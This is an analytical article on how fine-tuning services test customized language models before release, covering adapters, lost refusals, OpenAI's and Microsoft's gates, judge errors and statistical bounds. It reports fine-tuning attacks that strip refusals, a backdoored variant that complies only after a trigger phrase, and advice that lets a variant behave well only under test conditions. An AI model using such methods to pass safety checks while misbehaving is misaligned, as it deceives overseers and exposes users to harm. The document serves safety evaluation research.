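# Automated safety gates for fine-tuned models and what they cost

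## Customized models, lost refusals and the check before use

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as a law firm's contracts, a shop's customer chats or one person's old emails. Several companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads sample conversations, each with a user's message and the answer the model should give. The company trains the model on these using its own machines, then gives the customer an address for sending requests to the customized model. The customer never receives the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune their models in some way or had announced that they would, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy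 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

A customer starts from a *base model*, which here means a model that its developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. (Machine-learning papers often use "base model" for the raw model before any such training.) Each customized version is a *variant*. Training a variant to do the customer's task better can also weaken its refusals, sometimes badly, so some services automatically test every new variant and block the ones that fail. That test is the *gate*, and OpenAI and Microsoft both run one.

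### Adapters: small additions to a shared model

A language model is mostly a stack of large matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers x and turns it into another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every W, which leaves the service with a new full-size model for each customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W alone and to learn a correction beside it:

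W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is tiny next to d and k. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts out as all zeros, the variant is at first an exact copy of the base model, refusals included, and drifts away from it as training goes on. The learned A's and B's together are the *adapter*. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation.)

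A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, a common size in models of about seven billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536 trained numbers, or one for every 256 in W. The general formula for this total is r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula with these same sizes as its example.

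Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customized version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB by training only rank-4 updates to two weight matrices per layer. Storing a hundred versions this way takes about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

A service can add BA into W once. This adds no time per answer, but every variant then needs its own full copy of the model in memory. The service can instead keep the adapter separate and compute Wx + BAx for each request. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents a serving system built around this approach. Wx takes most of the computation and uses the same W for every variant, so the system computes it for a whole batch of requests at once, even when each request belongs to a different variant. It then adds BAx, which takes little computation, for each request separately.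 The adapters are stored in main memory. The system copies only those that the current batch needs to the graphics processor, and it checks the queue to fetch the next ones early.

Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from a single processor this way, limited by the size of main memory. They had in mind personalized assistants for "thousands or millions of users". Storage would allow that many, since a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million numbers, or 8 MB at two bytes each, and a million such adapters would take up about 8 TB (own arithmetic).

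### Why one adapter per person

The usual way to personalize a model is to add information about the user to the prompt, such as a written profile or a few relevant items from the user's past, without changing the model itself. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead trained an adapter for each user. They called the method OPPU, "One PEFT Per User" (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of methods that includes LoRA). One of their reasons is that users who own their adapters don't have to keep sending their history to a central model. The other is that training can pick up a more general pattern in a user's history, whereas looking up old items helps little when a new question resembles none of them.

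They have some evidence for the second claim. In a task where the model guesses which paper a researcher would cite, they removed the relevant parts of each user's history. Accuracy with lookup fell from 0.659, the same as with no personalization, to 0.626. The adapter trained without lookup stayed at 0.683.

These conditions were favorable, since the test users were the 100 with the longest histories for each task. Even so, the training sets were small, averaging from about 56 items per user for movie tags to about 960 for product ratings. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also describes a successor, PER-PCS, in which users share pieces of their adapters and assemble new ones from them. A service that worked this way would have model variants built from parts trained on different people's data.

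Tan and colleagues scored their adapters on accuracy, rating error and overlap with reference texts. None of these would register a lost refusal.

### Refusal, harm and the judge

A *refusal* is an answer that declines the request. *Harmful output* is an answer whose content could do damage or breaks the provider's rules, such as working instructions for a fraud. A variant can fail to refuse and still write nothing dangerous, because it rambles or sticks to general warnings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same variants and found that the two measurements did not agree.

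Reviewing hundreds of answers by hand for each new variant is impractical, so a gate uses a *judge*, a model or classifier that labels the answers. The gate sends the variant a set of harmful prompts, passes the answers to the judge and computes the *violation rate*, the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. If the rate reaches a set *threshold*, the gate blocks the variant.

The gate can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* blocks an acceptable variant, so the customer can't use it, and a *miss* lets an unsafe variant through to users. The judge alone can cause either. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it also answered safety questions with single characters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these answers unsafe. A gate with that judge could raise a false alarm over a variant whose only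 fault is answering in single characters.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own hardware. They then gave each variant 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. GPT-4 received the policy, the instruction and the answer, and scored the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate below is the share of answers that scored 5.

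| Training data (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless, general instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless, general instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

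(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on. The identity-shifting examples contain nothing harmful, but they train the model to identify as an absolutely obedient agent and to open every answer with a cheerful yes. The two bottom rows matter most for a gate because Alpaca and Dolly are the sort of data a well-meaning customer might upload, and one pass over either multiplied the rate at least fivefold.

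Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI, which heard of the results before publication, may have changed its defences since. But the attack still works. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 100 harmful examples, and refusal fell from above 0.9 to near zero on six open models.

Later evidence on harmless data is less uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing every safety-related question. They repeated each run with five random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and tested the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in all four pairings of model and dataset.

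They then had the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the same harmless questions. Trained on those answers, it lost far less of its refusal behavior, so the loss seems to come from new content rather than the mechanics of training. If that holds generally, it is a problem for personal adapters, because a person's own history is about as new to the model as any content could be.

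Results look milder in a follow-up from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on five harmless datasets with several adapter settings. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes over the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. Both 8-billion-weight models were about as harmful as before, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model had improved. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after ordinary LoRA training on harmless data. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in two models after LoRA training on school mathematics. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was about as harmful on average after training as before in the Vishnubhotla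 study, which also included school mathematics among its datasets.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while the milder result relies mainly on Llama Guard's classifications of harmful content. Either way, a service cannot infer that a variant is safe because its training data were harmless, or because another variant trained the same way is safe. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a violation rate of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though part of that gap may come from chance in how the variants worded their answers. A threshold between those two rates would block one variant and pass the other.

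Evidence on training for a single person is more indirect. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways to learn individual preferences, including a separate reward model for each person. Such a model scores candidate answers by how much that person would like them, and a developer can then use the scores to train another model that talks to users. Personalization lowered results on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. However, each of the three datasets had only five to eight users, and in two of them the users were simulated. The results are a reason to test personal adapters, but they don't show how many would fail.

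### Four places to check

A service can look for trouble in the training data, in the training run, in the finished model and in the live traffic.

Checking the **training data** first can stop a bad job before anyone pays for it. When Qi and colleagues ran OpenAI's general moderation tool over their 100 openly harmful examples, it flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, and OpenAI's own check on fine-tuning data stopped none of them. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so a better filter would have helped. But no filter they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the identity-shifting examples, and Alpaca contains nothing to flag. A data check also requires the service to read the data. For a personal adapter, that data is someone's private history, which ownership of the adapter should protect.

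The service controls the **training run** even when it doesn't control the data. It can mix in examples of refusals or use a training method designed to preserve safety. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the original model's 5.5%. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, combine this approach with a data check. They use a "teacher" model, trained to refuse harmful prompts, to filter such prompts out of the customer's data and then to guide the training.

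The gate tests the finished model, so it can detect lost refusals whether they came from harmful examples, an obedient persona or a set of innocent instructions. However, it measures them only on the prompts it sends. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that ended in three nonsense words and to refuse ordinary harmful requests. On the plain test prompts, the variant's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, not far above the original's 1.8%. With the three words at the end of each prompt, it was 63.3%. A gate that used only the plain prompts and a threshold of, say, 10% would have passed the variant.

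**Live traffic** is the last place to check. A *serving-time classifier* checks requests and answers while the variants are in use and blocks those it labels harmful. A model like Llama Guard can serve both as this classifier and as the judge. One classifier can cover every variant on the service, so its running cost grows with the number of requests. A gate has to run again for each new variant, even if the adapter is small and its owner will ask few questions.

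## The gates that fine-tuning services run

OpenAI and Microsoft each outline their gates in their developer documentation. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, so the two companies have tested fine-tuned versions of some of the same base models, including GPT-4o, under different rules.

### OpenAI's gate

A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service uploads a file of at least ten example conversations. OpenAI scans the file and rejects it if too many of the examples break its usage policies. If the file passes, OpenAI trains the variant, saving a usable copy (a checkpoint) after each pass over the data. OpenAI runs the safety gate after training is complete.

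OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* says that the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm, ranging from broad ones such as violence to narrow ones such as sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own preset threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples fail in any one category, however well it did in the others. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company checks all fine-tuned models, so a model trained on only ten training examples is presumably tested too.

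The customer receives a message naming the failed categories and can look them up in the job's event log, under the type `moderation_checks`. OpenAI suggests using these categories to decide what to retrain. For help writing extra examples, it points customers to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It also advises them to run their own tests to check that the fine-tuned model suits their use.

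OpenAI's definitions of "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" are circular. "Advice", for example, is defined as advice or guidance "that violates our policies". A customer who fails one of these four categories learns little about what went wrong. The definition of "illicit" is clearer, since it covers advice or instructions for illicit acts and gives "how to shoplift" as an example.

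It is also unclear whether OpenAI tests the checkpoints it keeps. The customer can use any of the last three, but the guide describes only a test of "the resulting model". If OpenAI tests only the final version, a less safe earlier one could get through. The final version may well be the safest of the three, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an early dip in safety. Some error messages that developers have posted mention an evaluation of a "snapshot", which could mean that OpenAI tests every checkpoint.

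### Microsoft's gate

When Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it wrote that it wanted to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the two checks the company runs.

The first gate runs before training, when Microsoft scans the customer's data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of it exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which kinds the scan found.

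In the second check, which is the gate, Microsoft tests the finished variant the way it tests the base models. It simulates a conversation and looks for the same four kinds of content in the variant's answers. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the variant and gets a message naming the categories.

Microsoft doesn't describe the simulation in detail, but it does describe a tool that customers can use to test their own applications. In that tool, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the purpose attacks the application, and a second GPT-4o model rates the risk of the content from very low to high. The gate may work similarly, since it relies on what Microsoft calls its built-in risk and safety metrics.

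Customers can't change the thresholds, and their custom content filters don't affect the result. The data check can be just as rigid. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described an organization that needed violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft's data check rejected the examples even though the organization had approval to modify its content filters.

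Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer. It doesn't store the training data as part of the test and keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This is good for privacy and would suit adapters trained on someone's personal history. But it leaves no record of whether a variant passed easily or barely, so nobody can later work out what a different threshold would have done.

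The 2025 version of Microsoft's document names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as the models covered. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists a different set of models that customers can fine-tune: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o4-mini, GPT-5 in private preview and four open models, including Llama-3.3-70B. A customer who pauses a job on one of the OpenAI models can deploy the partly trained variant only after safety evaluations, which suggests that the gate covers all the OpenAI models on the list. It is unclear whether the gate also covers the open models.

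Customers can also choose to deploy a fine-tuned OpenAI model automatically when training succeeds. In that case, the gate may be the only test the model gets before it answers users.

The two companies look for different things. The table pairs their categories by name and definition, so the match is only approximate.

| Microsoft's categories | Closest categories at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening |
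| Sexual | sexual; sexual/minors |
| Violence | violence |
| Self-harm | self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent |
| (none) | illicit; advice; propaganda; sensitive; highly-sensitive |

The last row matters most because a variant that readily explains how to commit fraud would fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category but under none of the four categories Microsoft lists. Microsoft may test for more than it lists.

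Neither company publishes its test prompts, its thresholds, how many prompts it uses, what share of variants it blocks or how long the test takes. Keeping the prompts secret makes sense, because a customer who knew them could train a variant to refuse only those. But publishing the share of variants blocked would help outsiders judge the gate without helping anyone get past it.

### Failures that developers could not explain

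Little has been published about these gates, so most of what outsiders can learn about how they work in practice comes from complaints on developer forums. These anecdotes can help show how a gate can go wrong, but not how often, because developers whose jobs go smoothly have little reason to post and readers can't inspect the data behind a complaint.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analyzing it. The variant failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then repeated an older job whose variant had passed, with the same data, seed and settings, and the new variant failed too. A reply stated that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and recommended waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. It didn't explain what had gone wrong. (Its writer refers to OpenAI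 in the third person and may be a forum moderator.)

This can happen without a fault in the service. Microsoft's fine-tuning guide warns that the same seed and settings can, in rare cases, produce different results, so a borderline variant might pass once and fail the next time. But the reply suggests a fault at OpenAI's end. Customers can't tell whether the test or the variant has changed.

In other cases the gate failed before it produced a result. A developer posted the log of one job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Training took 47 minutes, and a test called "refusals_v3" began immediately after. The first attempt ended in an internal error after 11 minutes and the second after another 30. When the third attempt also failed, the job failed. Several others reported the same problem, some after trying completely different datasets.

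That was in February 2026, according to *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The poster, who later got the same error in three jobs on two other base models, asked whether a variant is usable when the test itself breaks down. The "failed" status in the earlier thread suggests that it isn't. If so, OpenAI blocks what it cannot test, which is the safer choice, but an outage then holds up every new variant regardless of quality. That would be a serious weakness for a service that retrained millions of personal adapters.

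The error messages in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* name single categories, such as hate, so OpenAI seems to test each category separately. Developers there also complained of long waits, but these logs all come from tests that crashed, so they don't show how long a successful test takes.

One reply in the February thread advised the developer to train the variant with a very specific system prompt, so that the new behavior appears only in its intended application and the variant still refuses in OpenAI's test. This is sensible for an honest customer, but if it works, that is because OpenAI tests the variant under different conditions from those in which people will use it. The same reply warned that adding examples of refusals to the training data can backfire, since the first scan may reject the file because of the harmful requests in them. A customer trying to repair a variant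 in the way OpenAI suggests could run into this problem.

Complaints about that first scan are similar:

- In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer ran two jobs at once on the same data. They differed only in whether the standing instructions carried the label "system" or "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other.
- The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had a file that OpenAI accepted for training GPT-3.5 but rejected for its newer models. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in it, even at a very strict setting.
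- *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports the same mismatch between the public tool and the scan.
- In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a developer removed everything that OpenAI's tool flagged, and the data still failed Microsoft's check.

If these accounts are right, a customer can't rely on the public tool to find out in advance whether a file will pass.

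### Who pays for a failed run

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails the data check, or for a training run if the finished model fails the gate.

OpenAI's guide has no such rule, but one complaint suggests that the company does the same. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer reported spending about $500 to train a model to write a specialized computer language. The job failed for "harassment", although the developer insisted that the data contained no negative words. The developer said OpenAI had also wrongly flagged several earlier jobs, but had let those go because they cost only about $5 each. OpenAI's automated support then said that the developer hadn't been charged, because the job had failed.

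The no-charge rule gives the service a reason to avoid false alarms, since each one loses it the price of the training and whatever it spent on the test. The loss could be large for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a reasoning model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying examples. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, these jobs pause automatically once they reach $5,000, and customers can choose to continue. If the no-charge rule also covers these jobs, a single failed test could cost Microsoft thousands of dollars.

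Not charging for failures also helps a customer who is trying to get an unsafe variant through the gate. The customer loses only time on each failed attempt, and the message listing the failed categories shows where to adjust the data. A service could limit retries, but that would also hurt customers whose models were failed by mistake.

For a variant that passes, Microsoft charges for training, for use and for every hour that the variant is deployed, even if nobody uses it. It also removes a deployment after 15 days without a request, though the customer can deploy the variant again. These terms suit a company with a few busy variants, but they would make little sense for a million people who each ask their own adapter a handful of questions a day. Microsoft counted hundreds of customers using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so its gate has probably never run at anything near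 that scale.

### OpenAI's wind-down and Microsoft's invitations

OpenAI is closing the service that its gate protects. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI announces the change. Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start. |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs. |
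| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI removes fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs. |

Other variants will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. After January 6, the gate will have no new variants to test on the self-serve platform, but some that passed it earlier will still be in use. The notice gives no reason for the closure, and nothing in it suggests that safety was the cause. OpenAI is also shutting down its Evals platform, where customers could run their own tests, on November 30, 2026. It recommends Promptfoo as a replacement.

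Microsoft, by contrast, has been expanding its fine-tuning service. Three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 regions at lower prices. It also planned to keep offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after OpenAI stopped, but only to customers who had signed up by the end of March 2026. Microsoft's gate is therefore the only one of the two documented gates that will still have new variants to test in 2027.

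Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, its most capable fine-tunable model, by invitation only, and interested customers have to contact its sales staff. OpenAI offers the method only for o4-mini, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Microsoft doesn't give a reason for its restriction, which could have as much to do with computing capacity as with safety. The restriction limits risk in a different way from a gate, because Microsoft can vet customers before any training takes place. This can work for a few hundred businesses, but a service with an adapter for every user can't invite each of them individually, and even a trustworthy user can end up with an unsafe variant by accident.

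### Other services, and adapters that leave

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists tests of the finished model among existing defenses, citing OpenAI and Microsoft. These two citations don't show whether Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Together, Fireworks or Tinker, the fine-tuning service of Thinking Machines, run such a gate. Any of them may do so, or may instead rely on checks of the training data or live traffic.

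Even a good gate only controls what happens on the service's own machines. OpenAI's and Microsoft's gates can stop a variant of GPT-4.1 altogether, because the customer has no copy of the base model and an adapter is useless without it. But anyone can download the base model of an open model, so if the service also lets customers download their adapters, customers can run a variant on their own hardware even if it failed the gate's checks.

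The service could release only adapters that pass. That would protect a customer who doesn't know that a variant no longer refuses harmful requests, but it would do little to stop a customer determined to get such a variant. That customer could still use the training data to train the same adapter elsewhere, or download an approved adapter and train it further.

This is especially awkward for personal adapters, which Tan and colleagues wanted users to own. If the base model is open, a user who really owns an adapter can move it to a machine with no gate.

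## How a gate reaches its verdict and how often it is wrong

OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish the details of their scoring, but any such gate's verdict depends on what counts as a bad answer, how accurate the judge is, how many prompts the gate sends and where the threshold is set.

### Counting refusals or counting harm

A gate can count the answers that fail to refuse or the answers that contain something harmful. Lee and colleagues used small sets of harmful examples to strip six open models of their refusals, then scored the answers both ways. Their refusal test checked the first 400 characters for a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "sorry", and also required the text to be fluent. To measure harm, they used Llama Guard to label the same answers safe or unsafe.

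The two scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, or about one in nine. In 8,917 of these cases, the answer didn't pass as a refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe. In the other 736, the answer passed as a refusal but Llama Guard rated it unsafe. One model, asked for a program that steals a company's data, replied only that this "is highly illegal and unethical". The reply doesn't help with the theft, but a gate that checks for stock refusal phrases would count it against the variant.

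A gate's verdict can depend on whether it counts refusals or rates how safe the answers are. Lee and colleagues tried to protect their models by freezing about half of the layers during the harmful training. One of the models, OLMo-2-13B, refused almost nothing afterwards, with or without the freeze. But Llama Guard rated 89–95% of its answers unsafe without the freeze and 23–63% with it. A gate that only counted refusals would not have detected this improvement.

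Counting refusals can also make a variant look safer than it is. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, and the variants fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original model. They then scored the answers to hate-speech prompts with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text. The variants refused most of these prompts, but some of their other answers were more toxic than anything from the original model. One was a threat to kill the reader for voting.

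Harm is therefore the better basis for blocking a variant, though the refusal rate is worth recording too. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a category between direct refusal and full compliance called "safe partial compliance", for answers that leave out anything dangerous but still help. It counts these answers as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Why over-refusal needs its own test

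A variant that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts, so a gate must also test it on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

A safety test that uses only harmful prompts can miss large differences in how often models refuse harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions. For harmful questions, one version's training answers gave a stock refusal and then a reason, while the other's gave only the reason. Both versions complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts. On a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, the first version answered 39% and the second 71%.

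Kim and Kim started from raw models with no safety training, so the effect may be smaller in a customer's variant. Still, if a customer repairs a failed variant by adding stock refusals, the repaired variant could pass the gate but refuse many harmless questions.

Over-refusal also needs a different judge. Kim and Kim checked their safety judge, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, against 120 answers, half of them refusals. It labelled 98.33% correctly, which is all but two. They then compared it with human labels on answers to harmless questions, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The same judge scored only 0.48. It accepted answers that seemed to comply but dodged the question, for example by refusing first and then offering generic suggestions. A judge with stricter instructions scored 0.81, and WildGuard, a widely used classifier,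 scored 0.60. (Five graduate students labelled the 550 answers, but no two labelled the same one, so it is unclear how often people agree with each other on this task.)

The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Zhang and colleagues report that the same models refused about 12% of the prompts in an older test, XSTest, and 40% of those in their own collection. They made their collection hard on purpose, keeping only prompts that at least one model had refused. In their benchmark of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, complied with fewer than half of the 1,100 test prompts. The fair comparison for a customer's variant is therefore with its base model, which may already refuse that often.

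OpenAI and Microsoft list no category that covers over-refusal. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a general testing platform that tests for it separately from safety, using four test sets. A gate could do the same and warn the customer about a bad result without blocking the model, since a variant that refuses too much mainly inconveniences its owner.

### How often the judge is wrong

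Developers validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on the same answers. This gives two error rates: the share of harmful answers the judge misses and the share of safe answers it flags. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for four open judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, then measured them again after a language model had rewritten the answers as stories. A human annotator confirmed that the rewriting hadn't changed which answers were harmful.

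| Judge (Eiras and colleagues) | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Safe answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |

Each answer counts for two percentage points here, so the small differences mean little. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 answers when only their style changed.

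*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study collected 6,642 human labels on four open models' answers to harmful requests, most of them reworked to get around refusals. On a balanced sample, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining them didn't help much, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

These results probably overstate how often a gate would be wrong, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the researchers also suggest that a judge that works well on one model's answers can fail on another's because the second model writes differently, and this applies directly to fine-tuning. Every variant writes a little differently from its base model, and a personal adapter is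 trained to do so.

The effect of these errors on the measured violation rate is easy to work out. Suppose the true rate is v, and the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. The gate will then measure, on average,

m = s·v + f·(1 − v)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from an equivalent formula and solve it for the true rate:

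v = (m − f) / (s − f)

On the original answers, Llama Guard flagged 96% of harmful answers (s = 0.96) and 12% of harmless ones (f = 0.12), so the measured harmful rate is m = 0.12 + 0.84v, where v is the true rate. A variant that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 12% and fail a 10% threshold. A variant with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate of about 29% (own arithmetic).

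The 12 points shouldn't be subtracted from every result, because f depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues on lost refusals, the same version of Llama Guard rated practically none of the answers from four of the six untouched models unsafe. Those models refused nearly everything, and a plain refusal is easy to judge. The safe answers in the Eiras study came from a collection of responses to attempted jailbreaks, and were presumably harder to judge. Subtracting 12 points from the result for a variant that mostly refuses would hide real harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns about sharing one set of error rates across models, and recommends that evaluators report whether they have done so.

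To estimate s and f separately for each variant, people would have to label some of its answers. In an example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the judge is right about 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other. Estimating the true rate with an interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human labels. A million variants would need 200 million labels (own arithmetic). A large service would therefore have to use the same error rates across variants, and could at best check them regularly on samples from different base models, harm categories and writing styles.

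### What a clean result can prove

Even if the judge is perfect and a variant gives no harmful answers to n prompts, its true violation rate could still be above zero, because the test may by chance have left out prompts that elicit harmful answers.

If the true rate is v, the chance that one randomly chosen prompt gets a safe answer is 1 − v. The chance that n independent prompts all do is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

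(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For any higher v, a clean result would be even less likely. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Prompts, all answered safely | 95% upper bound on the violation rate (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean result on all 330 prompts of Qi and colleagues would put the overall rate below 0.9%. For any single use, such as fraud, there are only 30 prompts, so a clean result would rule out only rates above 9.5%. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. With ten prompts per category, a clean result in one category would rule out only rates above 26%. A variant that helped with one fraud request in ten would have a clean result on ten fraud prompts about 35% of the time (own arithmetic).

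The bound holds only if the prompts are independent and representative. Thirty rewordings of the same question are far from independent, since a variant that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others, and they may provide little more information than five different questions would. To be representative, the prompts must be a random sample of the harmful requests the variant will actually get. No public benchmark is such a sample, and a service can't draw one for a variant that nobody has used yet. Strictly, the bound applies only to requests like those on the list. Qi and colleagues trained a variant to misbehave only after three nonsense words, and the bound doesn't cover that behavior, however many ordinary prompts the gate sends.

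The bound also weakens when the judge misses harmful answers. If the judge catches only 64% of them, as the HarmBench classifier did with stories, 330 answers without a flag put the true rate below 1.4% instead of 0.9%. With ShieldGemma, which caught 30%, the bound would be 3% (own arithmetic).

Users can also repeat a request. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, a variant scolded the user for a hateful request the first time and complied with the same request the second time. If a variant answers a dangerous request 5% of the time, a user who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer (own arithmetic). A test that sends each prompt once estimates the average rate per attempt, which is much lower than the success rate of a user who keeps trying.

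### Fixed limits and limits on change

The simplest rule is a **fixed limit**, which blocks every variant whose violation rate is above, say, 10%. The alternative is a **limit on change**, which blocks a variant whose rate is more than, say, five percentage points above the base model's. OpenAI and Microsoft describe preset thresholds but don't say which kind they use. Deniz and colleagues set a threshold for each test on their platform and compare successive versions of a model, so a service could use both kinds of limit.

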